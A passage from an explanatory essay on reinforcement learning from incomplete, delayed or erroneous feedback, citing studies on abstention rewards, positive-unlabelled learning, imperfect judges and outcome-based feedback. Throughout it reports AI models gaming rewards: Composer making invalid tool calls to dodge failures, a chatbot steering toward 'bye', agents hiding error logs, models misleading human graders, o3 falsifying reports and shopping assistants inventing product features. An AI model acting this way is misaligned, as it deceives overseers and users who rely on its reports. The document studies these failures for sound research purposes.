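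Computing a baseline for each task requires several judged attempts at the same task. In RLinf's setting, each request has one suggestion and one reaction, so GRPO's group comparison doesn't apply. Even where an agent can make several attempts, verdicts may be too scarce. If it makes eight attempts at each task and engineers review a random tenth of all attempts, fewer than one task in five has the two verdicts needed for a comparison.

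### Two cases at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad rewards in production. One involved the tool calls Composer uses to read files and run commands. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. The developers fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

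In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but their reward function never discouraged further questions, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

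The post charts the editing rate, but it doesn't state how often Composer made broken calls, how much either fix helped or what the new reward function was. The cases are good evidence that these incentives affect real products, but they don't show how strong the effects are.

The first problem was easier to fix because a broken tool call is rarely useful. A clarifying question is sometimes the best response, so counting every question as a failure would replace one bad incentive with another.

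### Choosing a reward for not attempting

If the training program can detect when the agent avoids a task, developers can give avoidance a reward c between the rewards for failure (−1) and success (1). Attempting a task with chance of success p then has a higher expected reward than avoiding it if 2p − 1 > c. To make the agent attempt a task only when its chance of success is above t, developers set c = 2t − 1.

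Cursor used this approach for Tab, its code-completion model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes rewards that teach the model to show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. These are the rewards 1, −1 and −0.5 from the formula above, after adding 0.5 to each and halving the result. The real reward function is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. When training subtracts a baseline from the rewards, the 25% threshold holds only if cases without a suggestion stay in the training data.

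Experiments on factual questions, where the model can avoid answering by saying that it doesn't know, show how strongly such rewards can affect behaviour. A program scores this response, so no verdict is missing, but the incentives are the same. *TruthRL* (2025) proposed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes abstaining better than answering when p, the probability of a correct answer, is below one half.

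*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before training, the model answered 23% of questions correctly and 44.5% wrongly, so about a third of its answers were correct. After training, it abstained on 83% of questions and answered only 11.9% correctly. When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, it stopped abstaining and answered 37% of questions correctly and 63% wrongly.

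Both results fit the thresholds, but the first model also abstained on many questions it could have answered. Gao and colleagues trace this to early training, when many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always earns more than the group's average. In one run with small batches, the model soon abstained on everything. All attempts then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

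Their remedy is to reward abstaining only if no attempt in the group is correct. They also begin by training on a mixture of this reward and one that treats abstaining as a failure. When they used only the second reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because later training had no abstentions to reinforce. A coding agent could stop asking useful clarifying questions in the same way if its trainers counted a missing verdict as failure for too long.

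### When silence has different causes

Some of the clearest comparisons between dropping episodes and counting them as failures involve answers that reach a length limit before giving a result. *DAPO* (2025) argues for dropping these answers because a penalty can punish sound reasoning for being long. Dropping them made its training more stable and improved performance.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its developers trained a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of answers. One rule they compared was to drop unfinished answers and compare the finished ones only with each other. Under this rule, the finished answers became more accurate, but fewer answers finished and the overall share of correct answers fell. They call this a form of reward hacking.

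A baseline for each task does not prevent this problem, because one style of work can be more accurate when it finishes but less likely to finish. Suppose careful reasoning finishes 40% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases, while quick reasoning always finishes and is right 60% of the time. Training then favours careful reasoning if unfinished answers are dropped (80% against 60%), but quick reasoning if they count as failures (32% against 60%). In Skywork's training, counting unfinished answers as failures shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy when the model later had a 32,000-token limit.

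The better rule seems to depend on why answers don't finish. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that dropping unfinished answers helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens and hurt at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning models, found that unfinished answers were more often repetitive or showed no sign of ending at a limit of 20,000 tokens. A long limit therefore probably cuts off mostly bad answers, while a short one also cuts off many good ones. The meaning of human silence may change with time in the same way. A code change with no review after one day may just be waiting its turn, but after three months, it may be that nobody wanted it.

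Results for coding agents are also mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that dropping episodes cut off by time, length or turn limits made rewards fall until training collapsed, although an earlier project had reported that dropping them made training more stable. The developers attribute the difference to their harder tasks and more extensively trained starting model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found no benefit from dropping overlong episodes in small tests, and the developers kept them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many attempts hit the limit that dropping them discarded most of the batch. Too few attempts were left to compare, and the model stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the limit so that good attempts could finish.

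### Silence as dislike

Counting silence as failure causes a different problem when people rarely respond even to good work. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, and the training data labelled the rest as negative.

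The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave them. But hearts are an imperfect measure of quality, and the model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the developers relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

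Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When the developers gave the heart reward a large weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. In the reward 2ap − 1, the chatbot had partly learned to raise a, the chance of a reaction, instead of p.

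### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled learning treats silence as a missing label instead of a negative one. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys this setting, in which some examples have a positive label and the rest have none. A medical record, for instance, lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but the patient may have others. Similarly, if users copy a chatbot's answer, they probably like it, but they may also like answers they don't copy.

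In the simplest case, every positive example has the same probability c of getting a label. Researchers call this assumption *selected completely at random*. For copying, it means

P(user copies x) = c × P(user likes x)

Developers can train an ordinary model to predict copying, treating every uncopied answer as a negative example, and then divide its predictions by c, the share of liked answers that users copy. If c is 20%, an answer with a 15% chance of being copied has a 75% chance of being liked. The model ranks answers correctly even without the division.

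Finding c is difficult. As with thumbs up and thumbs down, developers cannot tell from the counts alone how many users were satisfied. They could measure the copying rate in a group of answers that practically everyone likes, which would be c, but they would need outside evidence that people like those answers.

Often c also varies from case to case, as it did with "bye", and becomes a function e(x), the *propensity* to react to a good answer. Bekker and Davis explain that developers can correct for this propensity if they know it, but otherwise need further assumptions.

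### Can preference be separated from the tendency to react?

ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method from the previous section, uses one model to predict whether the user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user is inclined to react. The two predictions define four groups: liked and active, disliked and active, liked and passive, and disliked and passive. Only users in the first group copy the answer. When a user does nothing, the method estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of the other three groups.

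Suppose a factual answer has a 60% chance of being liked and a 50% chance of meeting an active user. The probability of silence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the probability that a silent user liked the answer is

0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 43%

For a casual reply with the same chance of being liked but only a 10% chance of meeting an active user, the probability that it was liked despite the silence is 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.94 = 57%. Training therefore counts the two silent cases as 43% and 57% liked instead of as disliked. It then updates the two models, recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

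Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with methods for selection bias, positive-unlabelled learning and noisy labels. The table shows how much of the variation in users' true preferences each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Best earlier method | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

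ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, but earlier methods had already achieved most of the improvement over counting silence as dislike. In one test, a Qwen2.5-7B chatbot trained with ImplicitRM's rewards responded safely to 93% of harmful requests, compared with 91% for the best alternative and 84% when silence counted as dislike.

The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased rests on two assumptions. The first is that the estimated group probabilities are correct, which is true only if the method has already separated preference from the propensity to react, and the data may not allow that. The second is that, for a given answer, whether a person likes it is independent of whether they are inclined to react.

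Suppose users copy 30% of a chatbot's factual answers and 6% of its casual ones. One explanation is that they like 60% of each kind, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only a tenth of the casual ones. Another is that they like 60% of the factual answers and 12% of the casual ones, and copy half of what they like in both cases. Both explanations predict these copy rates, but the chatbot is equally good at both tasks under the first and poor at casual conversation under the second.

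Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, state that the probabilities for preference and propensity cannot be separated in general because only their product is observable. They prove that if both probabilities follow logistic formulas of the kind σ(β₀ + βx), the data can determine the two formulas but not which one describes preference and which describes propensity. Their estimation method needs an extra assumption to settle this, such as that preference has the larger coefficients. The proof relies on features that take many values, so it does not help with the two kinds of answer above.

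ImplicitRM has the same symmetry. Swapping its two models leaves the predicted copying rates unchanged, and its training formulas treat both models alike. So its good results do not show that it can separate the two in general.

The experiments are also a limited test, because Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback by hiding some of the positive ratings at random. According to their appendix, every liked answer had the same chance of remaining visible. This is the simple case with a constant c, but they designed ImplicitRM for a propensity that varies. They also tested only cases where 10% to 90% of liked answers got a reaction, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand.

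In the example, the copying data cannot show whether users like 60% or 12% of casual answers, but a small number of direct judgments could. If reviewers who share the users' tastes judged 100 casual answers chosen at random, they would approve of about 60 in the first case and about 12 in the second.

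## Error: verdicts that are wrong or given too early

A small random sample can show how good the agent's work is only if people judge it correctly. An engineer with twenty minutes to review a large code change may miss a bug, or may reject sound code because the approach is unfamiliar. Suppose every task promptly gets a verdict, so the only remaining question is whether V equals Y.

### Random errors

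In the earlier notation, ε₊ is the chance that bad work passes and ε₋ is the chance that good work fails. If p is the true share of good work, the share that passes is

pass rate = (1 − ε₋) × p + ε₊ × (1 − p) = ε₊ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) × p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (pass rate − ε₊) / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)

Suppose engineers pass 20% of bad work and fail 10% of good work. If 55% of tasks pass, the true share of good work is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 50%. In 1,000 tasks, 450 of the 500 good ones pass, and so do 100 of the 500 bad ones.

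The company needs to know both error rates to do this. It can estimate them by having senior engineers re-examine some tasks with no time limit. Mistakes in these estimates will affect the result. For example, if the company wrongly thought that only 10% of bad work passed, it would put the share of good work at 56%.

Statisticians call the denominator, 1 − ε₊ − ε₋, Youden's J. As long as the error rates are the same for everything the agent does and J is above zero, better methods have higher pass rates. For example, when J is 0.7, a method that succeeds 90% of the time passes 83% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time passes 55% of the time. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 28, so the company needs about twice as many verdicts (1/0.7²) to detect it as it would if the verdicts had no errors. If J is zero, good and bad work pass equally often and the verdicts contain no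 information. If J is negative, bad work passes more often than good work, so training favours it.

The company could also correct each verdict before training by using (V − ε₊) / J as the reward. A pass then earns 1.14 and a fail earns −0.29, which average 1 for good work and 0 for bad work. But this hardly changes a policy-gradient update. The baseline cancels the subtraction, and dividing by 0.7 only makes the updates larger, as a higher learning rate would. GRPO's rescaling cancels the division too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, notes that two published corrections are applied after the rescaling for this reason. When error rates are constant, the correction is therefore more useful for measuring an agent than for training it.

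Training often works despite many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But another model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In further experiments with a fixed training budget, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 31 points, depending largely on the model.

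### An automated judge for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained one such agent, UI-TARS, on the verdicts of a small model that can read images. This judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

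The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux. On a third of them, they compared the judge's verdicts with correct labels to estimate its error rates on each operating system. They used the rest to train the agent with PPO, then measured the agent's success rate on three public benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
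| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdicts, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in every comparison, but the pattern of gains doesn't match the theory. For an agent trained on a single system, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, and Sumyk and Kosovan note that such changes should not matter on average. It should help more when one agent is trained on all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them. Yet the average gain was 5.1 points with separate agents and only 1.6 with a shared one. Larger updates may explain part of this pattern. Chance may also contribute, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The experiment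 is stronger evidence that an imperfect judge can train an agent than that the correction is the reason it can.

Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In the coding example, suppose ε₊ rises from 20% to 40% while the true share of good work stays at 50%. The pass rate then rises to 65%, and a company that still uses the old error rates will calculate that 64% of the work is good.

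### Errors that depend on how the agent works

Error rates can also differ between an agent's methods, which a single pair of rates does not show. Suppose the agent can work carefully and succeed 80% of the time, or work quickly, write a polished summary, and succeed 60% of the time. On the careful work, engineers make their usual errors, passing 20% of bad changes and failing 10% of good ones, so 76% of it passes. The summary makes them less critical of the quick work, so they pass 60% of the bad changes and fail only 5% of the good ones, and 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 81% of it passes. Training therefore favours the worse method, and correcting both pass rates with the usual error rates does not change the order.

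*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong verdicts by using a deliberately faulty checker to train small models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors, and some very common errors in which the checker rejected correct answers, mostly slowed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Another added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

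Passing wrong answers did more damage than failing correct ones. In one run, the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the model learned to begin with that word while still doing mostly correct arithmetic. In another, the word was "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64% in the first run and 0.6% in the second, compared with 86% when the checker made no mistakes.

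Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the rewarded feature were initially better or worse than average. If they were worse and already fairly common, training reinforced a bad way of working. If they were worse but rare, the model usually stopped producing them before they became common.

The overall error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or slightly below the correct one caused a plateau. A checker that accepted errors in only one direction passed fewer wrong answers at first, but gave worse results because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

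Using a perfect checker for one update in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but it only slowed a collapse. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second update, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct answers. Needing a perfect checker this often is discouraging for a company that hopes to repair a fast, faulty reward with a few careful human verdicts.

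Agents do not exploit every lenient error. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests in a programming benchmark inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. Exploitation depends on whether the agent can find a way of working that triggers the error, and reviewers who see only part of the work can give it many such ways.

### Graders who see only part of the work

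The earlier example of an agent that hides error messages shows how this happens. The person who grades the installation sees only the log, where either a success message or an error would normally appear. If the agent hides the error, the log is blank, as it would be if the agent had never tried the installation.

Lang and colleagues distinguish the true return of a run, G, from the return as it looks to the person, G_obs. After seeing a log, the person considers which runs could have produced it and how likely each one is:

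G_obs = sum over possible runs of (believed probability of the run, given the log) × (G of that run)

Suppose a working installation is worth 10, an untouched system 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because it takes longer to diagnose. On seeing a blank log, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. A blank log therefore looks worth 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are:

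| What the agent does | True return (G) | Return as it looks (G_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so it learns G_obs and trains the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious person would prevent this. If the person thinks there is a 90% chance that a blank log hides a failure, they value a blank log at −5.4. Hiding errors then looks worth 2.3, which is less than normal logging.

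But suspicion can also distort the agent's behaviour. Suppose an installation has a 10% chance of success. Trying it with normal logging is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, so the agent should leave the system alone. However, a suspicious person would value the resulting blank log at −5.4. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the person rates even a visible failure, at −5, above a blank log.

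Lang and colleagues define two errors to describe these cases. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which runs look better than they are, counting the others as zero. The underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which runs look worse than they are. Compared with the best policy, another policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ is higher and the return looks higher
- *overjustification* if E⁻ is lower but the true return is also lower

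Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the hopeless installation is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues also describe a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor is better informed, but the meeting is less useful. A coding agent might similarly spend most of its effort on long reports and unnecessary tests that help people see how good its work is.

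Their main theorem states that standard RLHF leads to at least one of these two problems whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof is short. For any policy, the averages satisfy

G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher G_obs than the truly best policy but a lower G. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

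The theorem assumes that the log is determined entirely by what happened, that people choose between runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the returns they expect, and that there are unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues consider this model of people optimistic, since real reviewers make other mistakes. But the theorem describes only the end point of perfect training, not how far an ordinary training run moves towards it. The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, because its definition refers only to averages.

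Beliefs matter because the person doesn't know how the agent behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average return correctly, even without seeing any logs. Engineers can get closer to that accuracy by learning how an agent tends to behave, but each update may change its behavior.

If trainers know what people believe when they see each log, they can try to infer G from the comparisons. In Lang and colleagues' small simulations, this method produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so trainers can't learn whether people would mind the difference, however much feedback they collect on the same logs.

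The beliefs are also hard to know. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further, but its guarantee fails if the trainers' model cannot represent what people believe. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) instead treats training as a game between the agent and a monitor, because tests on a fixed model show little about how deception changes in response to repeated feedback. A simpler remedy for the installation is for the company to start the software after every run and show the person whether it works.

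### More convincing, but not more correct

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and a reward model trained on human judgments scored them. In the second, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

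The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge work the models produced before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
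| Questions, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The question-answering models produced better fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

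In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model did not see the passages. The question-answering model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward only arguments that sounded good.

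When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as the reward rose. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They tested only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short.

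*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that they chose the restriction deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either and many companies have to shorten their training texts. But a hurried reader who has the passage can still catch some false claims that a reward model without it can't.

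The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's work after the model is trained. They don't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. The critique suggests that the effect is much less likely when the agent has enough information to be right and the grader has enough to check the answer. Both teams agree that the incentive to mislead exists.

More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared two versions from OpenAI's o3 line of reasoning models, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late. Further training led each version to believe either that the grader rewarded completing the task or that it rewarded honesty. The early version falsified reports about equally often under both beliefs, while the late version's rate depended much more on which belief it held. If this holds for other models, graders'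 blind spots will matter more as reinforcement learning continues.

### Feedback after the outcome

A person can see all of an agent's work and still judge it too early. If a shopping assistant recommends a television, the customer's rating at the end of the conversation is partly a prediction of how good the television will be. The customer bases that prediction on what the assistant said, so the assistant can earn a better rating by making the television sound better.

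Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose waiting until the evaluator has seen an outcome. Because real outcomes take time and bad ones can hurt people, they simulate them, and call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It has four steps:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
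3. A language model simulates what happens next, for instance that the customer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such interactions with their outcomes, and the assistant trains on the choice.

The simulation of the outcome does not use the assistant's claims. The assistant can still persuade a customer to buy the wrong television, but falsely claiming that it has 8K resolution does not change its resolution in the simulation.

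Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. In simulations with Llama-2-7B, a small model, training on immediate feedback produced satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase score of −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With training on feedback given after the outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18.

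Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly newer model as shopping assistants with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

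| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same ratings before the outcome. A company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the second, although the first led people to make much worse purchases.

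This is the main reason to accept delay. A quick verdict can be worse than a late one even if the reviewer is honest and attentive, because the reviewer has to predict the outcome and the agent can influence that prediction. The study shows the effect on real people, but they spent no real money, and language models gave all the training feedback.

How long to wait depends on how quickly later effects lose importance. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the part of the return that an evaluator has not seen after N periods can change a comparison by at most

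γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward per period − lowest reward per period) / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose a code change earns between 0 and 1 each week and γ is 0.9, so its total return is at most 10. After four weeks, the rewards still to come could change a comparison by up to 5.9, but after 26 weeks, by only up to 0.6.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulation avoids the wait, but its outcomes may not match reality. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation's mistakes are less harmful than a reviewer's, because the assistant's words do not cause them. They tested this by simulating outcomes with the much weaker model they were training instead of the large model. The purchase score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

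However, the assistant can still affect which products people buy. If the simulator leaves out the chance that refurbished televisions break, an assistant that recommends them will earn high rewards without making a false claim. Training will reinforce these recommendations, just as it reinforces behavior that exploits a reviewer's blind spot. Simulated outcomes therefore protect against persuasion, but an agent can still learn to choose products that do better in the simulator than in reality.

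The shopping test was also unusually easy to simulate, because a list of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. A simulator for code changes would have to predict how users will behave, what other teams will change and which rare conditions will occur. If the simulator could reliably predict bugs, the company could use it to find them before release. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

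Recorded outcomes avoid this problem in some settings. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has agents act through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, one of its methods adds a note to the agent's context listing the agent's past commitments and how they turned out. The agent can therefore see real outcomes without waiting weeks for them. But as with forecasts on questions that have already resolved, this works only if the agent's actions would not have changed what happened next.

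### Good work and good luck

Verdicts based on real outcomes can also be wrong. A sound code change may fail because another team alters a system it depends on, and a faulty one may stay in place because no user triggers the fault. Some late reports are false, as when a cardholder disputes a genuine payment.

Suppose that 85% of good changes and 35% of bad ones have caused no trouble after three months. Judging the work by this outcome would wrongly pass 35% of bad changes and wrongly fail 15% of good ones, compared with the engineers' usual 20% and 10%. J is only 0.5. Yet outcomes rank the careful and the quick method correctly, while engineers who have just read the summary do not.

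| | Careful work | Quick work with a polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 80% | 60% |
| Passes immediate review | 76% | 81% |
| Causes no trouble for three months | 75% | 65% |

Luck of this kind is random error, so it doesn't change which method scores higher on average, but the company needs more data to detect the difference. It would need about 170 outcomes per method for the difference to be twice its standard error, compared with 40 if verdicts were always right. With immediate reviews, more data would make the company more certain of the wrong answer.

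Some luck affects every change at once. If a cloud provider's outage causes many of one week's releases to fail, the company can use that week's average outcome as the baseline, provided the agent did not cause the outage.

Outcomes are a much poorer guide when a method usually works but occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose the agent saves time by changing databases without a backup, and one change in 100 destroys data. In 50 changes, there is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong. In that case, the risky method would score higher on outcomes if it did even slightly better in other ways, although an engineer reading the code would notice the missing backup immediately. Even when a disaster occurs, a pass-or-fail verdict counts it the same as a minor bug, so the reward should also reflect the size of the loss.

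A company could therefore ask engineers to judge the work before they know the outcome, and record the outcome separately. If 30% of approved changes with polished summaries later cause trouble, compared with 10% of other approved changes, the summaries are probably misleading the engineers. An engineer's objection to a change made without a backup is still valid even if the change causes no trouble.

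## How delay, selection and error compound

Real verdicts can be late, selective, missing and wrong at once. Gaurav Dhama of Mastercard published three papers in May 2026 about how this affects fraud labels. The one on label recovery, which is the source of the four questions between an action and its reward, begins with a simple illustration.

### From 10,000 frauds to 2,300 labels

A card network handles a million payments in a month, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent.

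| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is declined | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| The report misses the training date | 1,500 | 2,500 | 63% |
| The label is wrong | 200 | 2,300 | 92% |

Frauds go unreported when the amount is small, the cardholder doesn't notice or the bank absorbs the loss. No single step removes more than 40% of the frauds that reach it, but together the steps remove 77%, leaving 2,300. If the network counts every other approved payment as genuine, it will measure a fraud rate of about 0.24% instead of 1%. The 2,300 are also unrepresentative, because they include too many obvious frauds from banks that report diligently.

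Because the shares multiply, fixing one step helps less when the other steps lose more. If every report arrived in time, the network would have 3,680 correct labels, a gain of 1,380. If there were no losses at the other steps, the same fix would add 3,750.

### A limit on any learner

Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, argues that no learning method can escape these losses. The learner approves, challenges or declines each payment, at a cost between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total cost minus that of the best rule in some fixed set of rules. According to the theorem, the regret in the worst case satisfies

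regret ≥ c × √[(KT + D) × log N / (e × r × J²)]

- T is the number of payments, and K is the number of possible actions, here three.
- D is the sum of all delays, leaving out labels that never arrive.
- N is the number of rules in the set, or a similar measure of its size.
- e is the average share of payments that the learner does not decline.
- r is the average share of labels that do not go permanently unreported.
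- J is 1 − ε₊ − ε₋, where ε₊ is now the chance that a fraud gets a "genuine" label and ε₋ the chance of the opposite error.
- c is a positive constant.

The proof uses N possible worlds, in each of which a different rule is slightly better than the rest. The learner makes worse choices until it finds out which world it is in. Late labels delay this, which adds D to KT. Missing labels carry no information, so only a share e × r of the label information reaches the learner. Wrong labels shrink the visible differences between worlds by a factor of J, which multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/J², as with the engineers' errors. The bound then follows from standard results on how much information it takes to identify one of N options.

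In a typical network that Dhama uses as an example, e is 0.85, r is 0.70 and J is 0.9. The losses multiply, making the bound 1.44 times what it would be with complete and correct labels. Halving r would raise the bound by another 41%, rather than doubling it, because r is under a square root.

### Problems with the bound

Worse feedback plausibly slows learning in roughly this way, but the theorem supports the idea less firmly than its exact form suggests. Dhama gives no value for c, so nobody can calculate the limit for a real network, and the paper contains no experiment. The proof is brief and cites standard techniques without working through them for this problem.

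As e approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, but regret can never exceed T because each payment costs at most 1. The theorem therefore needs at least a condition that rules out such cases.

A deeper problem is that the learner chooses e. The theorem is supposed to hold for every learner, but its right-hand side depends on how often a particular learner declines payments. A learner could approve a few risky payments to gain information, which would raise e but let some fraud through. A limit on all learners would have to account for this tradeoff. Dhama acknowledges that declines come from the learner's own policy, and warns that a model can become overconfident about payments it always declines, but the proof treats e as fixed. At best, it gives a limit for learners that must all decline payments at the same given rate.

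The average decline rate also doesn't show which payments the learner declines. If half of all payments came from cards already known to be stolen, declining them would cut e to 0.5 without depriving the learner of any information it needs.

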